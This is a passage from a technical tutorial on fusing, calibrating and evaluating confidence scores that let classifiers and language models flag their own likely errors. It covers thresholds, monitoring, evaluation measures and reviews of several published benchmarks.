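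The formula also treats the 50 answers as independent. With hidden states of about 5,000 numbers, the estimate from the answers would then have a standard deviation of only about 0.003, so a prior of ordinary precision would hardly change the result. But answers from one model to the same question tend to share errors, and accounting for this realistically would give the prior more influence.

### When a signal is missing

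A signal can be missing because a sensor fails, a provider stops returning token probabilities, or the first frame of a series has no history. Bayesian updating handles this most easily, because a missing signal adds zero to the log-odds. In the example above, a run that passes the check but has no uncertainty score ends at 0.405 + 0.588 = 0.993, or 73%. Structured Bayesian Fusion does the same for runs with only one step, which have no evidence from earlier steps.

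A logistic regression cannot simply drop the term for a missing signal, because its weights were fitted together. For example, if two nearly identical signals each have a weight of 0.5 and one is missing, the other should have a weight of 1. The safest solution is to train a separate combining model for each common pattern of missing signals, such as one with activations and one without.

Leaving the residual term out of CANARY's formula unfairly raises an image's score, because ln(s_r) is never positive. For correctly labelled images, s_r is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its logarithm averages −1. A missing residual should therefore contribute −(1 − w), which is −0.1 when w is 0.9.

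These substitutions assume that signals go missing at random. If a tool check is missing in 5% of successful runs and 20% of failed ones, perhaps because the agent crashed before the check could run, its absence is evidence of failure. Bayesian updating then treats "missing" as a third result, which adds ln(0.05/0.20) = −1.39 to the log-odds of success.

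## Turning the score into a probability and a decision

A fused score can rank predictions well without being a probability. A user can't tell from a CANARY score of −0.75, for example, how often such predictions are right, and a meta-model trained on an artificial mix of errors may output 0.5 for predictions that are right 95% of the time. An engineer can correct this by fitting a mapping from scores to probabilities on the separate calibration set.

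### Three ways to fit the mapping

Platt scaling is a logistic regression with the score s as its only input:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s + b)))

Fitting sets the slope a and the constant b to the values that minimize cross-entropy on the calibration set. Suppose a fused score is a log-odds of 2.0, which is a probability of 0.88 before correction. If a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, the corrected log-odds are 0.6 × 2.0 + 0.3 = 1.5, and the probability is 0.82.

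Only two numbers have to be fitted, so a hundred errors are usually enough. But as *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025) notes, the result is biased if the true relationship doesn't have this shape. For example, if the middle scores are accurate and only the top ones are overconfident, any slope and constant that correct the top scores will distort the middle ones.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. It finds the non-decreasing function g that minimizes Σ(yᵢ − g(sᵢ))², where yᵢ is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. In practice, it averages neighbouring outcomes wherever they are in the wrong order:

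| Score | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Isotonic estimate | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The estimate of 1 for the top scores is based on two cases. Larger calibration sets have the same problem when errors are rare. Gogulapati's classifier made only 8 errors among its 5,000 most confident predictions, so a calibration set of 2,000 images would probably have hundreds of error-free cases at the top, all with an estimate of exactly 1. *Beyond ECE* (2026) tested this with boosted trees on 15 datasets. By its measure, the confidence scores were risky on 6 datasets without calibration, 3 after Platt scaling and 11 after isotonic regression. A simple safeguard is to add one right and one wrong case to each flat step before averaging, which would lower the top estimate in the table from 1 to 3/4.

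The amount of data isotonic regression needs depends on how many errors the data contain. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) calibrated five small language models' confidence in their answers to maths questions and found that 50 examples were often enough. But 50 answers from a model that is 95% accurate would contain only two or three errors. The researchers also found that a mapping fitted on one dataset or model may work on a second, even when a mapping fitted on the second fails on the first.

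Calibration can also make good probabilities worse. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) tested five methods on 21 kinds of tabular classifier. Platt scaling lowered cross-entropy by 9.75% on average but improved it in only 49.8% of cases, and isotonic regression raised it slightly on average. Beta calibration, which extends Platt scaling with a third parameter, improved it in 67.1% of cases. The strongest classifiers seldom benefited, though part of the harm may come from setting aside some of their training data for calibration. The calibrated probabilities are therefore worth comparing with the original ones on separate data.

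Temperature scaling fits a single number T. For a score s that is already meant as the probability of being right, *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the formula

s_T = 1 / (1 + ((1 − s)/s)^(1/T))

With T = 2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81. A score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 whatever T is, so temperature scaling cannot correct the artificially balanced meta-model described above. Platt scaling can correct it because its constant shifts all the log-odds.

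### When calibration changes the order

Any strictly increasing mapping, such as Platt scaling with a positive slope or temperature scaling of a single score, preserves the ranking of predictions. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two predictions, but it can create ties, as *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) points out. In the table, scores of 0.70 and 0.80 both become 0.5, so a threshold can no longer separate them. An engineer can break such ties with the original score.

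Temperature scaling of a softmax with three or more classes is different. It divides every logit by T before the softmax, which makes the top probability

MSP_T = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−(z_max − zⱼ)/T))

where the sum runs over all the other classes. The predicted label never changes, but two inputs can swap places. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give this example:

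| Logits | MSP at T = 1 | MSP at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

The second input has a very close runner-up and a distant third class. At a low temperature, the runner-up dominates the sum, so the ranking of inputs approaches a ranking by logit margin. At a high temperature, every class contributes to the sum, and the ranking approaches one by the gap between the top logit and the average logit. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a four-class example in which three images rank in a different order at each of three temperatures. With two classes, the sum has only one term, so temperature cannot change the ranking.

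Such swaps seem to matter little in practice. On CIFAR-100, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling made three networks much better calibrated but hardly changed how well they separated correct from incorrect predictions. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of language models that flag harmful content, reports that a single temperature reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing the error rate at any level of coverage.

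### Calibration within each context

Suppose 80% of a traffic-sign classifier's images are clear, with an accuracy of 0.95, and 20% are foggy, with an accuracy of 0.70. The overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90. A score of 0.90 for every image is therefore calibrated overall, but it is 0.05 too low for clear images and 0.20 too high for foggy ones. If half the images are foggy in November, the overall accuracy falls to 0.825, and the score is 0.075 too high on average.

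Calibration by group fits a separate mapping for each context. In this example, it replaces the constant with 0.95 for clear images and 0.70 for foggy ones. Ranking clear images above foggy ones raises the AUROC from 0.5 to 0.72.

Different groups of questions may need corrections in opposite directions. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) fits one temperature per group of questions for a model that chooses among listed options. For one group, the software had applied a temperature of 0.50, but the value fitted to the data was 2.10. With two options whose logits differ by 1, this increase lowers the top probability from 0.88 to 0.62. For questions with three to five options, the existing temperature of 1.76 was too high. A single correction for all questions would have worsened calibration for one of these groups.

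Groups can also come from the self-assessment. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) describes selective scaling, which trains a small network to guess whether each prediction is right. It then fits one temperature for the predictions the network classifies as right and another for those it classifies as wrong. For an overconfident classifier, the second temperature is typically above 1, which lowers the confidence of the suspected errors.

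Each group needs its own labelled data. Estimating a group's accuracy to within 2 percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 460 labelled images if the accuracy is 0.95 and about 2,000 if it is 0.70. Since only a fifth of the images are foggy, a random sample would need about 10,000 images to include 2,000 foggy ones. Deliberately choosing foggy images requires far fewer labels, and it does no harm as long as the engineer fits the groups separately.

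Several remedies help when a group stays small:

- Merge it with a group that has a similar error rate, as the uncertainty wrapper's decision tree does.
- Pull its estimate towards the overall accuracy. If 18 of 30 foggy images are right, adding 20 imaginary images with the overall accuracy of 0.90 gives (18 + 18)/50 = 0.72 instead of 0.60.
- Use one Platt slope for all groups and let only the constant differ, with a penalty on large differences.
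- Use a cautious bound instead of the best estimate, and accept that the system will refer more cases.

If a group is dangerous because it differs from the average, pulling its estimate towards the average is risky, and the cautious bound is the better choice.

An engineer can't list every context that matters. Multicalibration is a stricter requirement that a score be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups. Rabanser and Papernot describe a result by Gollakota and colleagues that provides a practical test. If a second model can predict the classifier's errors better than the classifier's own confidence does, that confidence is miscalibrated in some group. An engineer can therefore train a small model on weather, location, image size and similar facts to predict the difference between the outcome and the stated probability. If it succeeds on new data, its most useful inputs show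 which groups need attention.

### A threshold from costs

Once the probability is reliable, the threshold follows from the costs. Suppose a wrong accepted prediction costs 20, a referral to a person costs 1 and a right accepted prediction costs nothing. Accepting a prediction with probability p of being right costs 20 × (1 − p) on average. This is less than 1 when p is above 0.95. In general:

accept if p > 1 − (cost of a referral)/(cost of an error)

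*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) traces this trade-off between errors and rejections to the engineer C. K. Chow, who derived the optimal rule when the probabilities are known.

Suppose the system states a probability just above 0.95 for 1,000 predictions, but only 90% of them are right. It accepts them all and makes 100 errors, which cost 2,000. Referring them all would have cost 1,000. Underconfidence also costs money. If the system states 0.94 for predictions that are right 99% of the time, it refers each one at a cost of 1, when accepting it would have cost 0.2 on average.

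The expected loss from a referral should include the reviewer's mistakes. If the reviewer is wrong in 2% of cases, this loss is 1 + 0.02 × 20 = 1.4, and the threshold falls to 0.93. A tired reviewer with a long queue makes more mistakes, so the right threshold can depend on how many cases the system refers.

### A threshold for a target error rate

Often nobody can assign a numerical penalty to an error. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) mention how hard it is to set a penalty for an autopilot handing over to the driver. They instead let the user choose a maximum error rate for accepted predictions, then find a threshold that meets it with high probability.

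It is tempting to take the lowest threshold at which the calibration set shows an acceptable error rate, but that threshold may have passed by luck. *SIFT* (2026) gives a simple procedure that allows for this:

1. Choose K candidate thresholds, a maximum error rate r and an acceptable risk δ that the guarantee fails.
2. For each candidate, count the calibration cases that it accepts and the errors among them.
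3. Compute an exact binomial upper bound on the true error rate, like the bounds in the uncertainty wrapper example, at confidence 1 − δ/K.
4. Among the candidates whose bound is at most r, use the lowest.

Suppose r is 5%, δ is 5% and there are ten candidate thresholds, so each bound has a confidence of 99.5%. One threshold accepts 1,000 cases with 30 errors. Its observed error rate is 3.0% and its bound is 4.7%, which is below 5%, so it passes. A lower threshold accepts 1,200 cases with 48 errors. Its observed error rate of 4.0% is also below 5%, but its bound is 5.7%, so it fails.

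Strict error targets require many calibration cases. To guarantee an error rate of at most 1% with the same ten candidates, a threshold has to accept at least 528 cases with no errors.

Geifman and El-Yaniv use a binary search instead of a fixed list, so they test only about 13 thresholds on 5,000 images. For a CIFAR-10 network with 93.5% accuracy, they used the MSP as the score and set δ to 0.1%. The table shows the results on about 5,000 other images.

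| Maximum error rate | Coverage | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.49% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% |

*Learn then Test* (2021) applies the same kind of binomial test to ImageNet as one case of a more general method. Conformal methods also set thresholds from held-out cases, but they often guarantee only that the error rate stays below the target on average over repeated draws of the calibration set. The error rate at a particular threshold may therefore exceed the target. The standard version needs a loss that never increases as the threshold rises. The error rate among accepted cases can increase, because a higher threshold may remove mostly correct predictions. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) handles such losses by bounding how much a single calibration case can change the chosen threshold.

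These guarantees hold even if the score is poor or uncalibrated, although with a poor score the system accepts very few cases. They require correct labels, a calibration set that was not used in training the score, and new cases drawn independently from the same population as the calibration cases. They apply to accepted cases as a whole, so a 5% error limit can hold overall while a fifth of the accepted foggy images are wrong.

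The error rate among accepted images is an average over conditions, so it can rise when the mix of conditions shifts. Suppose 95% of the accepted images are clear, with 2% errors, and 5% are foggy, with 20% errors. The overall error rate is 2.9%. If the foggy share rises to 30%, the overall rate becomes 7.4%, even though the classifier's error rate in each condition hasn't changed. Setting a separate threshold for each condition protects against a change in the mix, but not against fog denser than any in the calibration set. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests, stronger image corruption and a move to a different hospital both pushed accuracy at a given coverage further below what a perfect ranking would achieve. Rejecting more cases is therefore a less effective remedy under such shifts.

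### Passing suspected errors on

A refusal helps only if the rest of the system can handle it. A car can look up the speed limit by GPS or alert the driver, and a train can stop, but an aircraft cannot stop in flight. In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues call a classifier fail-controlled if it has added software that turns suspected errors into refusals. They judge it by the share of errors it rejects and the share of rejected outputs that were wrong.

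*Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, a longer 2025 study by Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, describes nine designs. An input check looks for unusual inputs, an output check rejects predictions with a top probability below 0.8, and a safety wrapper rejects whatever either check rejects. Other designs combine several such classifiers. The tests included kinds of attack or fault missing from the training data, to simulate unexpected problems. All figures are percentages, and the errors are shares of all inputs.

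| Task and classifier | Check | Errors before | Errors after | Rejected | Rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network attacks, random forest | Safety wrapper | 12.3 | 2.5 | 22.3 | 43.9 |
| Network attacks, logistic regression | Output only | 24.5 | 1.7 | 62.1 | 36.7 |
| Network attacks, decision tree | Output only | 12.3 | 12.3 | 0.0 | None rejected |
| Metro train faults, random forest | Safety wrapper | 12.6 | 0.0 | 12.6 | 99.2 |

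In the first row, the wrapper removed four-fifths of the errors but also rejected many correct predictions. If an error costs 20 and a referral costs 1, the wrapper reduces the average cost per input from 2.46 to 0.72. It would reduce the average cost as long as an error costs more than about 2.3 times as much as a referral.

The near-perfect result on train faults probably reflects an easy test. About 12% of the test data came from a kind of fault missing from the training data, close to the 12.6% error rate, and the input check flagged all of it as unfamiliar. On network attacks, unfamiliar inputs made up a fifth of the test data, and the input check rejected 83% of them. But the forest had correctly labelled many of these as attacks, just as a classifier can recognize an ape of an unknown breed.

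The two output-only rows show that the same uncalibrated threshold can affect classifiers very differently. The decision tree always gave its label a probability of 1, so a threshold of 0.8 rejected none of its predictions, but it rejected most of the logistic regression's. Khokhar and colleagues conclude that each classifier needs its own threshold. They chose 0.8 after looking at the experimental results, so even the better figures may slightly overstate performance.

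Among the combined designs, voting left the fewest errors overall. Stacking was the only one that increased the number of correct answers, because its second-level model learned that a rejection often meant an attack or fault. This works only with two classes, because with more, a rejection doesn't indicate which label would have been right.

### What to monitor and when to refit

The engineer can detect some problems without labels by comparing the share of predictions the system accepts, the distribution of scores and the mix of contexts with those in the calibration set. A sudden rise in referrals is easy to notice, but a classifier that becomes confidently wrong is harder to spot because the system may accept as many predictions as before, or even more.

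Detecting that requires labels for accepted cases. Reviewers label the referred cases, but those labels don't measure errors among the accepted ones. The operator should also send a small random sample of accepted cases for review. If the target error rate is 2%, a sample of 500 should contain about 10 errors. A classifier meeting that target would produce 20 or more only about 0.3% of the time, so that many would justify an investigation. Rare contexts need extra samples because they contribute too few cases for their errors to noticeably change the overall rate.

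The right repair depends on what has changed:

| What changed | What to do |
|---|---|
| Only the mix of contexts | Keep the mappings if they are calibrated by group. Reset a threshold chosen for an overall error rate. A threshold chosen from costs can stay. |
| Accuracy at a given score, while the ranking still works | Refit the mapping on recent labelled cases, a few hundred for Platt scaling, and check the threshold. |
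| The ranking | Retrain the meta-model, for which a small share of new data is sometimes enough, then recalibrate. |
| The classifier, its image processing or its prompt | Test the whole self-assessment again before release. |

Logging each case's raw logits, score, context, software version and decision makes these repairs much easier. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* warns that a temperature fitted on rounded probabilities only approximates one fitted on raw logits.

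Frequent refitting gives the guarantee more chances to fail, because each new threshold carries its own risk δ of exceeding the target error rate. With a δ of 5% and a fresh calibration sample every week, two or three of the year's 52 thresholds could exceed the target even if the data have not drifted. A smaller δ reduces this risk but lowers coverage. Updating less often also reduces it, but leaves the system exposed to drift for longer.

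## Measuring how good the self-assessment is

A self-assessment can look good by one measure and poor by another. Five predictions are enough to compute the common measures by hand. In each row, the last two columns show what happens if a system accepts that prediction and every one above it.

| Rank | Score | Outcome | Error rate among accepted | Accepted errors as a share of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
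| 1 | 0.95 | Right | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.90 | Wrong | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 0.80 | Right | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| 4 | 0.70 | Right | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| 5 | 0.60 | Wrong | 2/5 | 2/5 |

### Measures of ranking

Four of the six pairs that contain one right and one wrong prediction are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. The AUROC doesn't depend on how many errors the classifier makes.

The risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among accepted predictions against coverage. The area under this curve (AURC) is the average of the fourth column, 0.297, and lower is better. If both errors were at the bottom, which is the best possible order, the AURC would be 0.130. The excess AURC (e-AURC) is the difference between these two values, 0.167.

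Papers compute these areas in different ways. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points with straight lines and divides by the width of the range, which would give 0.321 here. It also warns that the AURC of predictions pooled from several test folds can be quite different from the average of the folds' AURCs, because each fold has its own temperature.

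Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, proposed averaging the last column instead. They call the result the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), and here it is 0.20. It has a direct meaning. If one picks two predictions at random, it is the chance that the first is an error and scores at least as high as the second. For a large test set, it follows from the accuracy a and the AUROC:

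AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2

For the five predictions, this formula gives 0.16 instead of 0.20 because it treats coverage as continuous. The difference is the error rate divided by twice the number of predictions, so it is negligible in a test of normal size.

### How much a single error counts

In a list of N predictions ranked from most to least confident, an error at rank t adds (1/t + 1/(t+1) + … + 1/N)/N to the AURC and (N − t + 1)/N² to the AUGRC. In the example, the confident error at rank 2 contributes 0.257 of the total AURC of 0.297 and 0.16 of the total AUGRC of 0.20.

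The difference grows with the size of the test set. Among 10,000 predictions, an error on the top-ranked prediction adds 14 times as much to the AURC as an error on one ranked in the middle, but only twice as much to the AUGRC. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) gives the continuous version of the AURC, which weights each error by −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of predictions with a lower score.

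Confident errors deserve some extra weight because a threshold won't catch them, but a handful of them can decide a comparison. Traub and colleagues compared two scores on CIFAR-10. One had both the more accurate classifier and the better ranking, yet it had the worse AURC. It made 446 errors, and four very confident ones caused the first four peaks in its risk-coverage curve. The most confident errors were on ambiguous or mislabelled images, so the AURC may partly measure mistakes in the labels. Replacing the AURC with the AUGRC changed the top three of 13 scores on five of six datasets.

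### How accuracy distorts the AURC

If the order is random, the error rate is the same at every level of coverage, so the AURC equals the overall error rate (*When should we trust the annotation?*, 2026). A useless score on a classifier that is 95% accurate therefore has an AURC of 0.050, about the same as a perfect score on a classifier that is 70% accurate (0.3 + 0.7 ln 0.7 ≈ 0.050).

Subtracting the best possible AURC does not solve the problem, because the useless score has an e-AURC of 0.049 on the first classifier, while a useless score on the second would have 0.250.

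Sometimes the measure should depend on the classifier's accuracy. Jaeger and colleagues point out that some methods change the classifier as well as the score, for example by training it with a different loss. Each method then has its own set of errors to find. A method that makes the classifier worse may add errors that are easy to spot, which raises the method's AUROC.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for example, ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than a baseline that averages the softmax over 50 forward passes with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. But dropout had also made the classifier more accurate, and the baseline had the better (lower) AURC on both datasets, with 0.0052 against 0.0053 on CIFAR-10 and 0.067 against 0.073 on CIFAR-100. The baseline also had the better AUGRC in the results Traub and colleagues report.

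When the classifier is frozen, its accuracy is the same for every score, so the AUROC and the AUGRC always rank the scores in the same order. The AUGRC is the better choice when both the score and the classifier change.

Jaeger and colleagues wanted a common protocol because four research communities were working on the same problem with separate measures and baselines. Even ConfidNet and two closely related methods had never been compared. Jaeger and colleagues proposed testing how well each method detects the classifier's own errors under many kinds of distribution shift, and scoring all methods with a single measure, the AURC. Traub's group, which includes several of the same researchers, kept the protocol but replaced the AURC.

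### Calibration error depends on the bins

The average score of the five predictions is 0.79, and their accuracy is 0.60. The difference of 0.19 shows overconfidence, but an average can hide errors in opposite directions. The expected calibration error (ECE) therefore sorts predictions into bins by score and compares confidence with accuracy in each:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average score in bin b − accuracy in bin b|

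Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b. With ten bins of equal width, the predictions scored 0.95 and 0.90 share a bin and the other three each have their own, so the ECE is 0.39. It is 0.19 with five bins and 0.41 with twenty. With ten bins, it also rises to 0.41 if the software puts a score of exactly 0.90 in the lower bin.

Using more bins also increases the ECE that arises by chance. Suppose a perfectly calibrated score is close to 0.8 for all 500 answers in a test. With ten bins of 50 answers, the expected ECE is about 4.5 percentage points, and with 50 bins of ten answers it is about 10. An engineer can estimate this baseline for any test by drawing random outcomes from the stated probabilities and computing their ECE. A measured ECE near the baseline is not evidence of miscalibration.

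The ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped and averaged. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 language models in 14 languages. When they computed the ECE separately for 17 kinds of task and averaged the results, it was 7.2% in English and up to 9.8% in other languages. Pooling all held-out answers in a language gave an average of only 4.1%. Pooling lets overconfidence on one task cancel underconfidence on another, while chance variation in small groups raises the per-task figure, so the fair figure probably lies in between.

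### Why a proper score is needed

The ECE also has a more basic weakness, because a useless constant score can bring it to zero. A proper score rules this out. It is a measure whose expected value is best when the stated probability is the true one. The Brier score, the mean squared error used earlier for the uncertainty wrappers, is proper. If a prediction has a true chance p of being right and the system states c, the expected value is

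p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The expected Brier score is lowest when the confidence c equals p, the probability that the prediction is correct. For the five predictions, the Brier score is (0.0025 + 0.81 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.36)/5 = 0.26. Cross-entropy is also proper but penalizes confident errors far more.

The next table compares the original scores with two alternatives. The first gives every prediction a score of 0.60. The second gives the correct predictions 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 and the wrong ones 0.96 and 0.95. For the constant score, the AURC and AUGRC are averages over random orderings of the predictions.

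| Measure | Original scores | 0.60 for all | Perfect order, overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| AURC | 0.297 | 0.400 | 0.130 |
| AUGRC | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| ECE, ten bins | 0.39 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Brier score | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.37 |

The constant has a better Brier score than the original scores because their overconfidence worsens the Brier score more than their ranking improves it. The third set has the worst Brier score, although calibration could give it the best. Brier scores should therefore be compared after all the sets have been calibrated in the same way. The comparison also needs a reference value, because always stating the accuracy a as the confidence gives a Brier score of a(1 − a), which is 0.24 at 60% accuracy but only 0.0475 at 95%.

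Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated this on a larger scale, with 100,000 questions of varying difficulty and ten answers to each. Stating a confidence of 0.5 every time gave an ECE of 0.00 and a Brier score of 0.25. Stating each question's true chance of a right answer gave an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83, even though the stated confidence was the same for all ten answers to a question. So good results on both AUROC and a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score don't show that a system can tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. A test of that ability has to compare the system's confidence in different answers to the same question.

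For a system about to be deployed, the coverage and error rate at the threshold it will use matter more than any of these averages.

### A test plan

A fair test of a new score can follow five steps:

1. Fix every setting without the test data. This includes the layer, the penalty strength, the threshold, the number of bins and whether a high value means a reliable prediction.
2. Choose strong baselines. The minimum is the MSP, computed in 64-bit arithmetic, and a logistic regression on a few output scores. The regression should have the same labelled examples and as many tuning attempts as the new method.
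3. Test on ordinary data, on artificial shifts such as added blur, and on natural shifts such as images from a new site.
4. Train the meta-model several times from different random starting points and report every run.
5. Compute intervals by resampling whole groups of related items.

A natural shift in the data can reverse the ranking of two methods. Jaeger and colleagues tested a network trained with a special loss and dropout on microscope images of tissue. Its AURC was 0.004, compared with 0.010 for the plain MSP, but under a natural shift its AURC was 0.273, compared with 0.143 for the MSP.

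Artificial shifts can also be too easy. Du and colleagues gave their models the same test questions translated by people and by a language model. The models did better on the machine translations in all 23 combinations of test and language. On one reading test, they answered 98.8% of questions correctly in English, 97.7% in machine translation and 94.1% in human translation. Testing only on machine translations would have shown a drop of 1.1 points instead of 4.7.

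Step 5 matters whenever items are related. Suppose a test has 100 questions with ten answers each, and the correlation between answers to the same question is 0.5. The 1,000 answers then contain about as much information as 182 independent answers (1,000/(1 + 9 × 0.5)). An interval that treats them as independent would be less than half as wide as it should be.

Resampling whole questions gives a confidence interval for the difference between two scores' AUROCs. Each repetition draws 100 questions at random with replacement, keeps all ten answers to each, and computes the difference. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Both scores should use the same resampled questions so that hard questions affect both.

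Traub and colleagues drew 500 such samples (of single images) but ran significance tests on them as if each were a new observation. Drawing more samples can make such a test significant as long as there is some difference in the original data, a problem the interval does not have.

Resampling doesn't cover the variation between training runs, which is why the plan includes step 4.

### How to spot a weak baseline

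*Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (Arunan, 2026) reports a large gain from using activations. The method takes activations from five depths of a ResNet-50 classifier and treats them as signals, much like sound. It extracts frequencies, patterns at several scales (wavelets) and simple statistics. A small recurrent network then uses these to predict whether the classifier's label is wrong. The classifier was 94% accurate on CIFAR-10.

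| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| MSP | 0.505 |
| Three-network ensemble | 0.502 |
| Energy score | 0.529 |
| ODIN, a modified softmax score | 0.557 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.327 |
| Spectral method, average of three runs | 0.790 |

The problem is that Arunan's baselines don't match earlier results. The MSP had an AUROC of 0.93 in Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-10 test and 0.91 in Chen's. Jaeger and colleagues measured 0.937 for a classifier with 94.35% accuracy, almost the same accuracy as Arunan's classifier. Arunan suggests that finding errors on ordinary images is harder than detecting unfamiliar inputs, but the earlier figures are also for finding errors on ordinary images.

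An AUROC of 0.505 would mean that the classifier's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy, which is very unlikely for a normally trained network. An ensemble is even less likely to fail this way. One possible cause is a mismatch between the scores and the record of which predictions were right. The Mahalanobis result is also odd, since reversing that score would give 0.673, the best of all the baselines.

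The spectral method's own result is also weak evidence. Its three runs had AUROCs of 0.909, 0.500 and 0.962, averaging 0.790 with a standard deviation of 0.253. With only three runs, a standard 95% interval for the average extends 0.63 in each direction, so it includes every AUROC from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). The two successful runs average 0.936, about the same as the plain MSP in Jaeger's test.

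Arunan also used validation images to train the detector, to decide when to stop training and to measure the result, so the detector may have memorized some of the errors it was tested on. The frequency features may not have helped, since removing them raised the AUROC of the first run from 0.909 to 0.958. The change in frequencies between layers, which motivated the method, was only 1.9% higher for errors. That difference was statistically significant, but the measure alone would give an AUROC of about 0.54.

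Sorting the predictions by MSP and computing the error rate in each tenth can quickly expose a broken baseline before anyone builds on it. In Gogulapati's CIFAR-10 test, the error rate was 42.5% in the lowest tenth and 0.2% in the top half. If the error rate doesn't fall as MSP rises in a new experiment, the first thing to look for is a bug.

### A benchmark for reasoning models

Published scores for language models that reason at length are hard to compare, because each paper uses its own questions and models. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, tested many methods under the same conditions. They collected 347,496 written solutions from six open-weight models with 4 to 33 billion parameters. They trained the methods on ten sets of questions and tested them on six others, covering mathematics, finance, medicine,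 law and general reasoning.

Up to 100 configurations were tried for each method, with at most 3.2 million trainable parameters. The configuration used was the one that scored highest on a fifth of the training data, with the score defined as 0.6 × AUROC + 0.4 × (1 − ECE). The table shows averages over the test sets and models, with the standard deviation between models.

| Method | What it uses | AUROC | ECE |
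|---|---|---|---|
| ETTIN | Text of the question and reasoning | 0.672 ± 0.04 | 0.160 ± 0.01 |
| ETTIN-HGA | The same text, divided into steps | 0.670 ± 0.03 | 0.148 ± 0.02 |
| GNN-SB-GraphSAGE | Hidden states, each step linked to the next | 0.659 ± 0.03 | 0.154 ± 0.02 |
| SFHS-Conv | Hidden states in sequence | 0.653 ± 0.02 | 0.165 ± 0.02 |
| GNN-CD, best version | A probe's confidence and hidden states | 0.651 ± 0.02 | 0.174 ± 0.04 |
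| TLCC-Conv | Token probabilities | 0.639 ± 0.04 | 0.178 ± 0.03 |
| YVCE | Confidence stated by the model | 0.603 ± 0.06 | 0.279 ± 0.14 |
| PHSV | Hidden state of the last step | 0.598 ± 0.04 | 0.197 ± 0.05 |

None of the methods is good. An AUROC of 0.672 means that when a right answer is paired with a wrong one, the wrong one scores higher about a third of the time. ETTIN, a small text encoder that never sees the model's activations, ranked answers best. ETTIN-HGA had the lowest calibration error.

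Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe a persistent trade-off between ranking and calibration, but their table hardly supports it. ETTIN-HGA is the best calibrated method and is only 0.002 below the best AUROC. The differences among the top five methods are also no larger than the spread between models. But all methods were tested on the same six models, so one could still be slightly ahead on every model. A confidence interval for the paired differences would show whether one method is consistently better.

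Fusion methods, which train a probe and then feed its confidence into a second model, did not help. The best of them, GNN-CD, only matched simpler methods that use hidden states directly, and many others did worse. However, the fusion methods may have been short of data, because they used half the training data for the probe and the other half for the second model. The benchmark did not include agreement between repeated answers, because generating several long solutions per question would have taken too much compute.

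About 6.5% of the outputs are missing, mostly because the model returned nothing or repeated itself until it reached its length limit. A deployed system would have to handle these cases, although they are probably easy to recognize. On the medical questions, nearly every method's stated confidence was almost unrelated to accuracy. The questions may be hard to judge, but the same result from so many different methods is also a reason to check the answer key for errors.

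### Confidence under rewording

A user who changes "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question" would not expect the confidence to change. Xia and colleagues tested this with ten methods and 11 language models, on short factual questions in English. They used three measures:

- Robustness is 1 minus the standard deviation of the score across ten wordings of the instruction, counting only wordings that led to equivalent answers.
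- Stability is 1 minus the standard deviation across equivalent answers, out of ten sampled with one instruction.
- Sensitivity measures how much more the score differs between answers with different meanings than between equivalent ones.

The table shows results for science questions, averaged over the models.

| Method | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
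| The same after Platt scaling | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| P(True) | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| P(IK) | 0.68 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
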